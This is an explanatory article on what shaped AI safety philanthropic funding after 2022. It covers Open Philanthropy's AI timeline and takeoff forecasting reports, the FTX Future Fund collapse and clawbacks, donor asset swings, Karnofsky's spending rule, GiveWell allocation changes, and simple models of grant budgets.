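# What Moved AI Safety Funding After 2022: the FTX Collapse, ChatGPT, Donor Assets and the Forecasting Reports

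## The forecasting reports, the funders and the events of late 2022

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. AI companies pay for some of it, and a handful of philanthropic funders pay for much of the rest. The largest of these funders is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

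Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's researchers published forecasts of when very capable AI would arrive and how fast it would improve from there. AI safety budgets also changed a lot in those years, but it is hard to tell how much the forecasts contributed, because the same funders went through several other upheavals at nearly the same time. The fortune behind Open Philanthropy shrank, another large funder collapsed, and ChatGPT drew the attention of newspapers and legislatures to AI.

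### The reports

Two terms recur in the forecasts. "Transformative AI" means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Questions about the date of arrival go under the name "timelines", and questions about the speed of improvement around that date go under the name "takeoff". Four reports matter here:

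- 18 September 2020: Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, estimated when it would become feasible to train transformative AI. She used the computation performed by brains and by evolution as her yardstick, hence the nickname "biological anchors".
- 25 March 2021: Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the chance of AGI by a given year from little more than the length and size of the research effort so far.
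- 2 August 2022: Cotra, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, revised her own dates.
- 23 January 2023: Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, estimated the time between AI that could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson were researchers at Open Philanthropy. Cotra started with a very wide probability distribution over the computation needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She then assumed that better algorithms would steadily lower that requirement, while falling hardware prices and rising budgets would steadily increase the size of the largest training runs. The forecast date is when the largest runs reach the required computation. In 2020 she estimated a roughly 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median around 2050.

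In his priors report, Davidson deliberately ignored how close AI seems to be. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance that something will happen when all one knows is how often it has failed to happen. After *n* failures, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next try will succeed. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failure gives 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the whole period to 2036. Davidson thought this much too high, because the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the field's first year. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the figure for 2036 drops to about 4%. Counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years raises it again, since both were growing quickly. His weighted average was about 8%, and other settings he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

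By August 2022, Cotra had brought her median forecast forward by ten years, according to *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Her probability for 2036 had more than doubled, to about 35%. She gave her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first was that she now thought AI that could automate most AI research would be enough to meet the target, because it would quickly produce everything else.

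Davidson's takeoff report builds on Cotra's model. In his version, spending on AI rises as its value becomes obvious, and AI systems speed up AI research before they can do everything. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at about 50% and the chance of one shorter than a year at about 25%, and he called these numbers "not robust".

Open Philanthropy selects causes for their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive mainly affect its estimate of importance. Transformative AI in fifteen years would threaten more people now alive, and leave less time to prepare, than transformative AI in eighty. Davidson wrote that he had produced the priors report to inform Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. In *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander thought Cotra's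 report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Alexander was an outsider, but his expectation was reasonable.

Any such influence is hard to date for two reasons. Cotra released her report as a draft and warned that its conclusions did not reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view", so the organisation had not committed itself to acting on them. She also did most of the work between about May 2019 and July 2020, and an internal review followed, so colleagues who sat near her or reviewed the draft could have absorbed the argument months before anyone outside saw it. The same probably holds for the takeoff report, which Davidson posted less than eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared but almost certainly began before it.

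### Who pays for AI safety

Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook (now Meta), and his wife Cari Tuna. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, stressed in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) that Open Philanthropy recommends grants but is not a foundation and does not ultimately control how Tuna and Moskovitz distribute their wealth. In the very early days the approval process was an email to Tuna. Staff later made many decisions on their own, and by 2023 the couple had become more involved again. A forecasting report could therefore affect a grant by persuading the staff who recommend it or the couple who pay for it, and the same argument might not persuade both.

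Open Philanthropy divides its giving into two portfolios. The catastrophic-risk portfolio, which the organisation called "longtermist" until 2023 and "Global Catastrophic Risks" afterwards, covers AI, biosecurity and efforts to bring people into those fields. The global health portfolio covers most other things, from malaria prevention to farm animal welfare. Through 2022, about 30% of the money had gone to catastrophic risks and 70% to global health, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023). AI safety therefore competes for money with biosecurity inside its own portfolio and, through the split between portfolios, with global health work such as bed nets and vaccines.

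Three other philanthropic funders come up repeatedly:

- The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 and was gone by mid-November.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019, distributes mostly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, typically in the tens of thousands of dollars, often to individuals who want to retrain or to do research independently.

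These funders are connected. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have both given money to the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Future Fund supported some of the organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported. When one funder cut back, applicants turned to the others. A change in one funder's grants is therefore partly a response to what the others are doing, regardless of any published forecasts of AI timelines.

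### November 2022

| Date | Event | What it changed for funders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2022 | Meta's shares reach their lowest closing price of the year | The wealth behind Good Ventures |
| 10–11 November 2022 | The Future Fund's staff resign; FTX files for bankruptcy the next day | The second big source of money for catastrophic risks |
| November 2022, as FTX failed | Open Philanthropy pauses most new catastrophic-risk commitments | Grants to new and existing applicants |
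| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Public and political attention to AI |

The first and last rows are 27 days apart. The resignation date comes from the Future Fund team (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). Meta's low point came at the end of a long decline, and Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half over 2022.

The pause is the only one of the four rows that was a funder's own decision, and it was partial. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022) that it would keep its existing commitments and go on making some grants, mostly urgent ones that looked very likely to be worth the money. Calls for applications would stay open, but staff would mostly hold off on evaluating applications. He ended the pause on 30 January 2023. *We're no longer "pausing most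 new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) repeated the reasons he had given in November for a higher funding bar, meaning a higher minimum of good per dollar that a grant must promise. There were now more projects to choose between, the market had fallen ("particularly the fall in META stock"), and the community seeking money had been growing along with the rate of spending.

So even this one decision had several causes, and Karnofsky did not say how much each contributed. Annual grant totals are even harder to interpret, because the change in a funder's total from 2022 to 2023 combines the effects of the market, FTX, the pause and its end, ChatGPT and possibly the reports. Open Philanthropy had also decided that autumn to reconsider the split between its two portfolios, and Berger tied that decision to the loss of assets and the growing number of good catastrophic-risk grants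 on offer.

Open Philanthropy resumed normal catastrophic-risk grantmaking one week after Davidson posted his takeoff report on 23 January 2023, but the timing is weak evidence that the report prompted the decision. Open Philanthropy had paused grantmaking in response to the FTX collapse and the market, and had described the pause as temporary when announcing it.

### Confounders, rival causes and mediators

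Three terms from causal inference help distinguish these events by how each relates to the reports and to the funding. Mislabeling an event will distort the answer.

A rival cause is one that changed funding without influencing the reports. The clearest case is the collapse of FTX in November 2022. The biological anchors draft, the priors report and the two-year update were already public by then, and nothing in the takeoff report depends on the collapse. The fall in Meta's share price is another rival cause. Measuring the reports' effect on funding requires estimating how much each rival cause changed the budget and excluding that amount. Otherwise, the effect of a stock market slump would be wrongly attributed to the reports.

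Progress in AI is the confounder here because it influenced both the reports, or how people received them, and the funding. Cotra's main work on her first report began about three months after GPT-2's release and ended about a month after GPT-3's. The two models persuaded many people that bigger systems would keep getting better, and fast progress on some benchmarks was among her reasons for shortening her timelines in 2022. The same progress influenced the people who set budgets. Berger wrote that "continued rapid advances" had led him personally to expect more transformative outcomes from AI, and to rate avoiding bad ones as more important. Even if he and Cotra had never spoken, her forecasts would still have shortened as his interest in AI risk grew, so the two trends alone are not enough to establish influence.

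But the confounder does not explain everything in the reports. Cotra's top-ranked reason for the 2022 revision was her new view of what would count as transformative, which she reached largely through discussion with other researchers. Ideas like that could have influenced a funder independently of the news.

ChatGPT is harder to classify. It came too late to shape the three earlier reports, and probably too late to shape the main argument of the takeoff report, so it is a rival cause with respect to their contents. But it may also have affected how donors received the reports, which would make it a confounder too. A donor who read the biological anchors draft in 2023, after trying ChatGPT, may well have taken it more seriously than one who read it in 2020.

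A mediator is a step through which the reports could have changed funding. In an invented example, a report convinces Open Philanthropy's leaders to hire two more AI grantmakers, who then find $10 million of good grants that nobody would otherwise have had time to investigate. The hiring is a mediator, and the $10 million is part of the report's effect. An analyst who "controls for staff numbers" by comparing only years in which the team was the same size would exclude that $10 million and wrongly conclude that the report had no effect. An estimate of the report's effect should remove the influence of confounders and rival causes but include changes that happen through mediators.

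In practice, hiring can have more than one cause. Open Philanthropy started a large hiring round in 2023, but the new staff count as a mediator only to the extent that a report prompted the decision to hire them. If the loss of FTX money or the public reaction to ChatGPT prompted it, the new staff are a result of that rival cause.

The question is how much AI safety funding would have differed if the four reports had not been written but the stock market, the FTX fraud and ChatGPT had been the same. Some of what Cotra and Davidson concluded would have reached the same people anyway, because Open Philanthropy's staff talked about timelines constantly and other people were publishing forecasts.

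A mistaken forecast can move as much money as a correct one, so the effect of the forecasts on funding does not depend on whether they were right. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credited Cotra with foreseeing much of the AI boom, but judged that her headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible", since most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A forecast can also move money in an unexpected direction. A median of 2050 gave donors a reason to spend sooner if they had assumed that transformative AI was a century off, but a reason to wait if they already expected it within ten years.

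## How donor assets set the grant budget, and the fall of 2022

Arguments about AI timelines could change which grants Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to make, but their budget depended on how much money Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had and how many years they meant it to last. In late 2022 the staff used these two quantities to set a spending rule for the catastrophic-risk portfolio. Karnofsky described this in his post on ending the pause. The rule had replaced the pause about a month before his post, so it was already in force when Davidson posted his takeoff report.

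### Turning capital into a yearly budget

Staff began by ranking nearly all the grants the portfolio had made in the previous 18 months. Each team lead ranked the team's own grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leads. A grant was supposed to rank above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. The leads relied on rough estimates of impact and intuition. They sometimes split a grant into slices, because the first million dollars given to a project may do much more good than the next million. They also ranked some grants that the defunct FTX funders had made. The finished list showed which grants any total budget would have covered.

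Then they needed a total. Karnofsky estimated how much yearly spending would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years, with a 5% return after inflation as his example. A bank uses the same formula to work out the payments on a mortgage. If *K* is the capital, *r* the yearly return and *T* the number of years, the constant yearly budget is

*K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the portfolio holds $4 billion. The table shows the yearly budget at a 5% return, and the budget after a crash that halves the capital.

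| Years until the money runs out | Budget from $4 billion | Budget from $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $518 million | $259 million |
| 20 | $321 million | $160 million |
| 50 | $219 million | $110 million |
| Never | $200 million | $100 million |

In every row of the table, halving the capital halves the budget. Karnofsky wrote that the difference between 20 and 50 years "is not huge", and in the table it is about $100 million a year on $4 billion of capital.

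He also had to guess how much of Open Philanthropy's money the portfolio would get, and conservatively assumed 30% to 50%. This guess affects the annual budget more than the choice between spending over 20 or 50 years. If Open Philanthropy had $10 billion, a 30% share would support $241 million a year for 20 years, and a 50% share would support $401 million. A larger share can also make up for most of a crash. If the $10 billion fell to $5 billion while the share rose from 30% to 50%, the 20-year budget would fall only 17%, from $241 million to $201 million a year.

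Beliefs about AI timelines could affect the budget by changing the spending horizon. A donor who expects transformative AI within ten years has a reason to spend the money by then, and in the table this makes the budget about 60% larger than under the 20-year plan, with no change in wealth. Karnofsky did not cite an AI forecast as his reason for choosing 20 to 50 years. He called that range a rough picture and hoped other funders would have come in by the end of the period.

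The staff used the budget range and ranked list to set a cutoff, dividing the list into tiers and looking at what it would cost to fund everything down to each one. They agreed, "with a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 grants under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate and did not imply a long commitment. By dollars, about 40% of the portfolio's grants from those 18 months would have reached tier 4 or better, and about 70% tier 5 or better. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable single figure for the share that would have passed, and added that the other 45% had not been bad grants.

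Karnofsky expected catastrophic-risk funding to stay flat or rise, because there were now so many more good projects without a funder. Berger later estimated that the pool of fundable projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At 50% a year, a portfolio that kept 55% of its old grants would return to its original size in about a year and a half.

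The rule also left room for more spending, so it did not force a cut that year. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it reached the pace that would use up the capital in 20 years. In the invented $4 billion example, the fund would spend about $160 million a year and earn $200 million, so it would still be growing. The staff were holding money back for grants they expected to find later.

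Outsiders cannot check how the AI grants fared against the higher bar. Karnofsky defined the bar using particular grants his staff knew, and he did not publish the list, although several commenters asked for it and the heads of some grantee organisations offered to have their own tiers made public. The 55% figure combines AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, and it reflects the other causes of the higher bar as well as the market fall.

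### A model of one grant budget

A small model, in which all the numbers are invented, helps to separate those causes. All sums are in millions of dollars a year.

Berger wrote that where Open Philanthropy has no clear data, it assumes by default that a field's value grows with the logarithm of its total funding, *F*. Under this assumption, the marginal value of funding a field such as AI safety is *k*/*F*, where *k* stands for the field's importance. Each doubling of the field's budget adds the same amount of value, and the next dollar then does half as much good as it would have before the doubling.

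A funder with a funding bar of *b* wants to add money until the next dollar is worth exactly *b*. That happens when *k*/*F* = *b*, so the funder wants the field's total to be *k*/*b*. Other funders already give *f*. The funder therefore gives

*k*/*b* − *f*

but never less than zero, and never more than the staff limit, *c*. Assume for now that *c* is high enough not to matter.

To start, let *k*/*b* be 400 and let other funders give 200. The funder gives the remaining 200.

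Now the funder's assets halve, and the bar doubles. The bar would double for a donor who is the only funder in several fields like this one, because the donor's whole budget is then the sum of the *k*s divided by *b*. With other funders present, a smaller rise would be enough to bring spending in line with the smaller budget, so the doubling is an assumption of the model. The funder now wants a total of 200, which other funders already provide, so its gift drops from 200 to nothing.

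| Bar, compared with the start | Total the funder wants | Gift if others give 200 | Gift if others give nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| 1.25 | 320 | 120 | 320 |
| 1.5 | 267 | 67 | 267 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

When the bar for grants doubles, a sole funder halves its giving, but a funder that supplies half the field's money stops giving, because the whole cut in the desired total comes out of its own half. A 1% rise from the starting bar cuts the field's total by 1%, which is 2% of this funder's giving.

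No real funder behaved this sharply in 2022. One reason is that the money others gave to catastrophic risks did not stay constant while the market fell, since FTX went bankrupt that year. But the model shows why a drop in grants is poor evidence that a funder cared less about a field. An AI forecast that persuaded the funder would raise *k*, but the gift would still fall if the bar rose faster.

### The fall and half a recovery

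Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about 40% in the first half of 2022 and by roughly half over the whole year. By March 2024, according to Berger, they had regained about half of the loss, which left them about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. He attributed much of the swing, "but by no means all", to shares in Meta.

Meta's shares closed 2021 at about $336, fell to about $89 on 3 November 2022, ended that year at about $120, and traded at around $490 in late March 2024. When Berger wrote, the assets were still a quarter below their level at the end of 2021, even though Meta's share price was far above its own. Moskovitz had been gradually selling Meta shares to diversify, so he held fewer when the price recovered. Open Philanthropy's grants had also been drawing on those assets.

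Open Philanthropy recommended about $400 million in grants in 2021 and more than $650 million in 2022, and it expected to pass $700 million in 2023. The effect of the crash is clearer in its plans than in these totals. At the start of 2022 it aimed to roughly double its 2021 total that year, to about $800 million, and to triple it by 2025. It fell short of the 2022 target by around $150 million, the same size as the one large cut that Berger reported for that year, which fell on global health. He also said that Open Philanthropy no longer had a definite goal for 2024 or 2025.

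### Why global health took the cut

GiveWell is a charity evaluator that recommends cheap, well-tested health programmes, such as malaria prevention and vitamin A supplements. Open Philanthropy began as a GiveWell project and has been among its largest donors. In November 2021, with donor assets near their peak, Open Philanthropy committed $300 million to GiveWell's top charities for that year, up from $100 million the year before, and tentatively planned $500 million for each of 2022 and 2023 (Berger 2021, *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*). It reserved the right to revise the plan if the available assets changed materially.

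They did, and the revisions followed:

| Date | Assets, compared with the end of 2021 | Global health bar | Money for GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Down about 40% | 1,100 to 1,200 | $350 million for 2022 |
| October 2023 | Down about a third | Slightly over 2,000 | $300 million over three years |

In Open Philanthropy's units, a bar of 1,000 means that each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

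In *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) explained the logic of the first cut. Ideally, they wrote, Open Philanthropy would list every grant it could make over the next 50 years, rank them by cost-effectiveness and fund them from the top until the money ran out. The last grant it could afford would set the bar for funding. If assets shrink, the money runs out higher up the list and the bar rises. Nobody can write such a list, so they ran a simulation with rough assumptions. The results supported a bar at which Open Philanthropy would spend 8% to 10% of its remaining global health assets each year.

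Raising the bar for cost-effectiveness cuts the grants that fall between the old bar and the new one. Berger and Favaloro illustrated this with invented figures for two charities. A charity that distributes bednets might do 1,100 units of good per dollar with its first $10 million and 1,000 with its next $10 million, because it can move on to a region with slightly less malaria. A charity researching new malaria treatments might do 2,000 with its first $10 million and 500 with its next, because there are few qualified scientists to hire. If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050, the bednet charity loses half its money and the research charity loses nothing.

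In his 2024 review, Berger applied the same argument to the split between the two portfolios. He thought global health grants clustered around the bar, while catastrophic-risk grants ranged from far below it to far above it, so a fall in assets should cut global health funding more.

The difference in size can be large. Suppose the amount a portfolio can spend above the bar is proportional to 1/*b*^*a*, where *b* is the bar and a higher *a* means more of the portfolio's grants cluster near it. If the bar doubles, a portfolio with *a* = 1 keeps 50% of its spending, and one with *a* = 3 keeps 12.5%. The logarithmic field in the model, with a single funder, has *a* = 1.

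GiveWell's figures allow a rough check. Between July 2022 and October 2023, the bar rose from about 1,150 to about 2,000, and the yearly allocation fell from $350 million to $100 million. Those changes fit an *a* of about 2.3. This value only describes two data points, because other things also changed. For example, Berger and Oehlsen kept the gift larger than the bar alone would justify, partly out of obligation to GiveWell after a long partnership. Still, the value is well above 1, as Berger's argument requires.

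Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, gave a further reason. GiveWell had built up other donors, and its median projection was that they would give $421 million in 2024, up from about $117 million five years earlier. Those donors would fund the best programmes even without Open Philanthropy, so its dollars went to the programmes nearest the bar. The model reproduces this effect in the third column of its table, where a funder who shares a field cuts its giving most. In farm animal welfare, by contrast, there were few other donors, and some of the best projects would have gone unfunded if Open Philanthropy had withdrawn.

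Some of GiveWell's sensitivity to the market may also have come from its place in the budget cycle. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that about 75% of the global health spending Open Philanthropy planned for 2024 outside GiveWell came from budgets it had promised to programme officers in earlier years. It could not easily take that money back, whereas the GiveWell allocation was up for renewal.

Berger's contrast between the portfolios needs a qualification because of Karnofsky's tiers. If the cutoff moves from tier 5 to tier 4, the share of past catastrophic-risk spending that clears it falls from 70% to 40%, so 30% of the dollars sat in one tier next to the bar. We can't calculate *a* for this portfolio without knowing how wide that tier is in cost-effectiveness, but the portfolio was plainly sensitive to the bar too.

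The first GiveWell cut was smaller than the theory would predict. The 2022 allocation was $350 million, 30% below the planned $500 million, when assets had fallen by about 40%. Berger and Favaloro explained that GiveWell had meanwhile found far more good programmes than expected, worth at least $600 million against a forecast of $430 million. These opportunities were a reason to cut the allocation by less than assets had fallen. GiveWell lowered its own fundraising forecast for the year to between $500 million and $600 million. It expected other donors to give less too, which it attributed to financial markets.

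The market alone cannot explain the second cut. Assets were in better shape in October 2023 than in July 2022, yet the bar had nearly doubled. Berger and Oehlsen gave the lower assets as one cause. Another was that new global health programmes had found better uses for the same money. The third was a review of the split between the portfolios, prompted partly by "events in the world", which left Open Philanthropy expecting to spend less on global health than it had planned. They did not say how much each cause contributed.

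If the forecasting reports changed how Open Philanthropy divided its money, part of the evidence would be a cut in its global health budget, such as less spending on bednets. But the same cut would have happened if the leadership had responded only to ChatGPT or to the loss of the FTX Future Fund.

### Money was not the limit before 2022

Berger wrote in his May 2023 review that catastrophic-risk spending had historically been limited mostly by "the size and number of opportunities for productive grantmaking". He said those fields had matured enough over the previous few years to absorb more money, which led to growth in 2022. He added that the fall in assets that year made tradeoffs "much more direct".

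If he is right, wealth explains little of the growth in AI safety grants before 2022, even though Open Philanthropy's assets grew in those years. A funder that already has more money than good projects does not make more grants because its shares go up. It makes more when it finds more projects, when its staff have time to look at them, or when it decides that projects it used to turn down are worth the money. Cotra's 2020 draft, Davidson's priors report and GPT-3 all came out in this period, and any of them could have influenced that decision.

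The fall in assets should therefore also have reduced AI safety's funding from Open Philanthropy by less than half. The first grants to go would have been the marginal ones, which the funder had been making because money was plentiful. In the 2024 review, Berger gave the example of Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for when FTX's promises made resources look abundant. The grant would not have cleared the later bar, and Open Philanthropy eventually asked the owner to sell. Berger did not regard this as a failure in itself. He argued that a funder that would drop none of its grants after losing half its expected money had not been spending aggressively enough.

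His remark also counts against the idea that the portfolio had a fixed share of the money. If a lack of projects had held spending at about 30% of the total, then nobody had chosen that share by weighing AI risk against malaria. Open Philanthropy had to weigh them only once money was short. Its review of the split ended in 2023 with a plan to roughly double catastrophic-risk spending over the next few years if it could find enough projects above the new, higher bar. The crash therefore raised the bar for every grant, but it also forced a comparison between the portfolios that turned out fairly well for AI safety.

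A report on AI timelines would have had more influence after that comparison began than before it. Until 2022, an employee who became convinced that transformative AI was near could recommend an extra grant without taking money from anyone else. Afterwards, the employee had to persuade others that the grant was a better use of the money than bednets, and a long published analysis helps with that. Neither of the Berger reviews that describe the decision lists a forecasting report among the reasons for it, though Berger did say that rapid advances in AI had changed his expectations.

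### Tallinn's cryptocurrency

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, whose fortune was also volatile. He held much of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and bitcoin and ether each lost roughly two-thirds of their dollar value over 2022. Under the spending calculation above, a donor whose wealth was all in ether and who recalculated at the end of the year would have cut the yearly budget by about two-thirds.

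Tallinn did not have to cut his giving when the price of ether fell. A donor who expects a price to recover can keep giving at the old rate by selling more coins, and one without a large staff or many multi-year promises can change course quickly in either direction. His fund is an imperfect benchmark for what an AI safety funder would have done without the forecasting reports, even though he did not employ Cotra or Davidson. His assets crashed in the same year as Open Philanthropy's, for different reasons and probably by a different amount, so a difference between the two funders' grants in 2023 could reflect the price of ether as easily as the influence of a report.

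The crash in cryptocurrency prices also hurt the businesses around FTX. Applicants who lost FTX money were therefore asking for help from two donors who had become much poorer.

### Good Ventures up to 2026

Donor assets continued to recover after Berger's March 2024 review. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reported that Good Ventures' available assets had grown roughly 50% since the end of 2023. If those assets were about 25% to 30% below their 2021 level at the end of 2023, this growth brought them back to that level or slightly above it. However, the earlier figures covered all assets available to Open Philanthropy, not just those of Good Ventures.

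Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that Good Ventures was approaching the yearly spending it would need to give everything away in its founders' lifetimes. He called it a "central (and open) question" whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because of AI risk, which would shorten *T* in the spending sum. He raised the question because AI progress was faster and timelines were shorter. The answer would depend partly on whether Open Philanthropy could find projects able to use the money quickly and well.

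By the next spring Good Ventures was "eager to accelerate their giving", according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving had directed over $1 billion in 2025, up by more than half on the year before, and more than $200 million of it came from other donors. Its grants for technical AI safety research had more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million. Rising assets allowed that growth, but Berger gave other reasons for it. Better AI systems had made the research more productive, and the team had issued an open call for proposals.

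The largest change came in July 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the year's allocation, set at $175 million seven months earlier, would rise to $1 billion, and that the global health bar would drop from about 2,000 to about 1,000. As in 2022, but in the opposite direction, GiveWell's allocation changed by much more than the bar. It rose 5.7-fold while the bar halved, which fits an *a* of about 2.5, close to the 2.3 from the earlier cut. The bar was again not the only reason, because giving through GiveWell was also an easy way to spend a lot of money quickly without hiring. Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge.

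The leadership had acted mainly because they expected much more philanthropic funding in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others. They reasoned that this money would use up the cheapest ways to save lives faster, so it made sense to give more before it arrived. They warned that the money depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets" and might never appear. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that potentially billions in new capital could become available, and asked whether there would be enough fundable plans to use it well. Catastrophic-risk grantmakers had faced a shortage of such plans before 2022.

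The July announcement also explicitly gives AI timelines as a reason for a budget. If transformative AI arrives soon and goes well, it could make the world so much richer that global health giving becomes less necessary, so a donor with a fixed sum for global health should spend it sooner. Coefficient Giving said this was a secondary factor in speeding up its spending on malaria, and noted that Berger and Otis Reid, who leads its global health work, did not share the same timelines.

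Coefficient Giving did not name the volatile assets, but some donors in this field own shares in AI companies. Tallinn led the first funding round of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and Anthropic listed Moskovitz among the investors. The 2025 letter said more generally that the AI boom seemed "poised to drive a surge of new philanthropy".

The fall in donor assets in 2022 had nothing to do with anyone's forecast of transformative AI, but some of the gains in the recovery came from AI itself. This limits how far donor assets can serve as a rival cause. Progress in AI is already a confounder because it changes what donors and forecasters expect. It also makes some donors richer, so from about 2023 it could raise budgets even if it changed no donor's mind.

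## The loss of FTX money

Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune was as volatile as Moskovitz's or Tallinn's, and it rested on fraud. When FTX failed in November 2022, AI safety lost grants that people were already spending, as well as what Open Philanthropy had expected to become the largest source of money for catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had never received money from FTX, according to Berger. The collapse therefore affected its budget indirectly, because more projects needed a funder and Open Philanthropy had to expect much less from other donors.

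### Eight months of grants

The FTX Future Fund (2022) launched in late February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion in principle. Bankman-Fried and three of his colleagues funded it. Nick Beckstead, formerly a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund, and his team looked for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. AI was one of the fund's many interests, along with pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers. The fund also offered a prize for arguments that would change its AI forecasts.

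By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, a total that the American Bankruptcy Institute, or ABI (2023), later repeated. The money went out in three ways:

| Route | Grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff choices | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
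| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. In the regranting programme, the fund gave more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and its staff usually approved the grants they chose within 72 hours. The open call drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted about 4% of them.

AI safety probably got between 15% and 20% of the money given by the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent. A later count of the fund's grants up to August puts AI safety at about $32 million, and press reports put the whole foundation's giving at $160 million by September.

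More than half of the AI money up to June went through regrantors, in grants that averaged about $180,000. To replace it, a funder would have had to review dozens of small projects, many of which regrantors had chosen because they knew the people involved.

### Paid, promised and reclaimed

The fund counted grants when it made them, sometimes before the money arrived. In their resignation letter, quoted by Fortune (2022), Beckstead and his colleagues wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", but they gave no total. Some grantees had received nothing and others only part of what they expected. The losses also affected organizations that were not Future Fund grantees. Fortune (2022) reported that recipients were scrambling to replace the money, including ProPublica, an investigative newsroom with a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's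 foundation.

Grantees who had already received the money risked having to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, the managers of a failed company's estate can try to recover gifts that the company made while it was insolvent, typically going back two years, even if the recipients knew nothing about a fraud. The estate's lawyers gave a court-appointed examiner a list of over 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. They pursued the largest first and concluded that the smallest weren't worth the cost of pursuing, though many people with grants under $50,000 did receive letters asking for the money back. By the time of the examiner's report in 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, as Open Philanthropy noted in a summary for affected charities.

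The largest repayment with a published figure came from Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers service 80,000 Hours. Its British and American arms paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They paid part of this from FTX money they still held and the rest from other gifts, with the consent of those donors. A law firm's investigation had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud.

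Other cases dragged on. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had received about $4 million from FTX and says it had spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse. Lightcone offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate refused. Open Philanthropy declined to fund a settlement. According to Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, the estate filed more than thirty lawsuits within a few days in November 2024, several of them against political committees and non-profits.

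Totals that count the Future Fund's grants at face value overstate what AI safety had to spend, because some of those grants were reclaimed. If a charity received $1 million in 2022, spent it, and repaid it in 2023 out of another donor's gift, the grant databases show $1 million from each donor, but the charity had only $1 million to spend on its work. The size of the overstatement can't be calculated from the estate's figures, because they cover every kind of charity.

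### The Anthropic shares

FTX's largest payment to an AI organisation was an investment in Anthropic. In spring 2022, Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees led the company's $580 million funding round, and FTX put in about $500 million in return for shares. Anthropic's founders worried about AI risk, but the company was building its own large models.

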